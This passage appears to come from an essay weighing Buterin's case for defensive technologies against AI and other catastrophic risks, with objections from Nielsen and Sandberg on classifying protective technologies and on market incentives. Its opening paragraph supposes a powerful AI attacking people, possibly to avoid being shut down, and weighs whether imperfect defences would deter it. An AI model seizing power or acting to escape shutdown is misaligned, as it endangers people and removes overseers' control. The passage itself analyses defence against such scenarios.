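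Imperfect defences can still be useful, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not attack if it had a good chance of failing even partly. That risk would deter an AI that could wait, but perhaps not one that expected people to shut it down. An AI could also choose another weapon. Buterin admits that the biological defences don't cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized drones, but doubts that these could produce as sudden a victory as a biological attack.

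Buterin expects defenders to win eventually in software, because developers will be able to find every serious flaw before they release a program. Claude's proofs make this more believable than it was in 2025. But the backlog of repairs suggests there will first be a dangerous period when AI finds flaws in old software faster than people can replace it. Buterin's argument is therefore strongest if takeoff lasts many years, and weak if it ends before most of the old software is gone.

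### Which technologies count as protective?

Nielsen questions whether anyone can reliably sort technologies into protective and dangerous. Missiles that can survive an attack threaten terrible destruction, but they may also prevent a war. A missile shield looks defensive, but it might encourage its owner to strike first. Even vaccines can help an aggressor that vaccinates its own people before releasing a disease. Bostrom listed some forms of geoengineering as dangerous, while other people hope geoengineering will limit climate change.

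The effects of an invention are also hard to predict. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used it to develop stealth aircraft. If Cold War censors could miss the work's military use, a modern funding committee could make similar mistakes.

Sandberg, who tells this story, replies that prediction is easier in some cases. Before anyone built a nuclear bomb, people could tell that it would be unusually destructive, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Prediction also works better when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, but in a fast takeoff technologies may do neither. Still, people who disagree about whether a technology is good overall often agree about what would make it safer. Masks and air filters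 are fairly easy cases because they do little except protect. Nielsen recommends that independent groups regularly reassess the harder cases.

Markets are another reason for doubt. They reward safety well when customers can see the danger and bear it themselves. After several crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, rival manufacturers learned to build much safer aircraft. Preventing a pandemic doesn't bring the same reward, because most of the people who benefit never paid for it. Nielsen highlights Buterin's own remark that maximising profit will not necessarily direct investment to the right technologies.

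Taxes on risky technologies could correct some of this, and so could Buterin's proposal to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A hospital or laboratory would then have a financial reason to replace insecure machines. But no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions, so the threat of a lawsuit would be too weak for the worst cases. Governments can instead create a market by ordering protective technologies in advance. In 2020, the US government ordered hundreds of millions of doses of Covid-19 vaccines before regulators had approved any, which let manufacturers start production during the trials.
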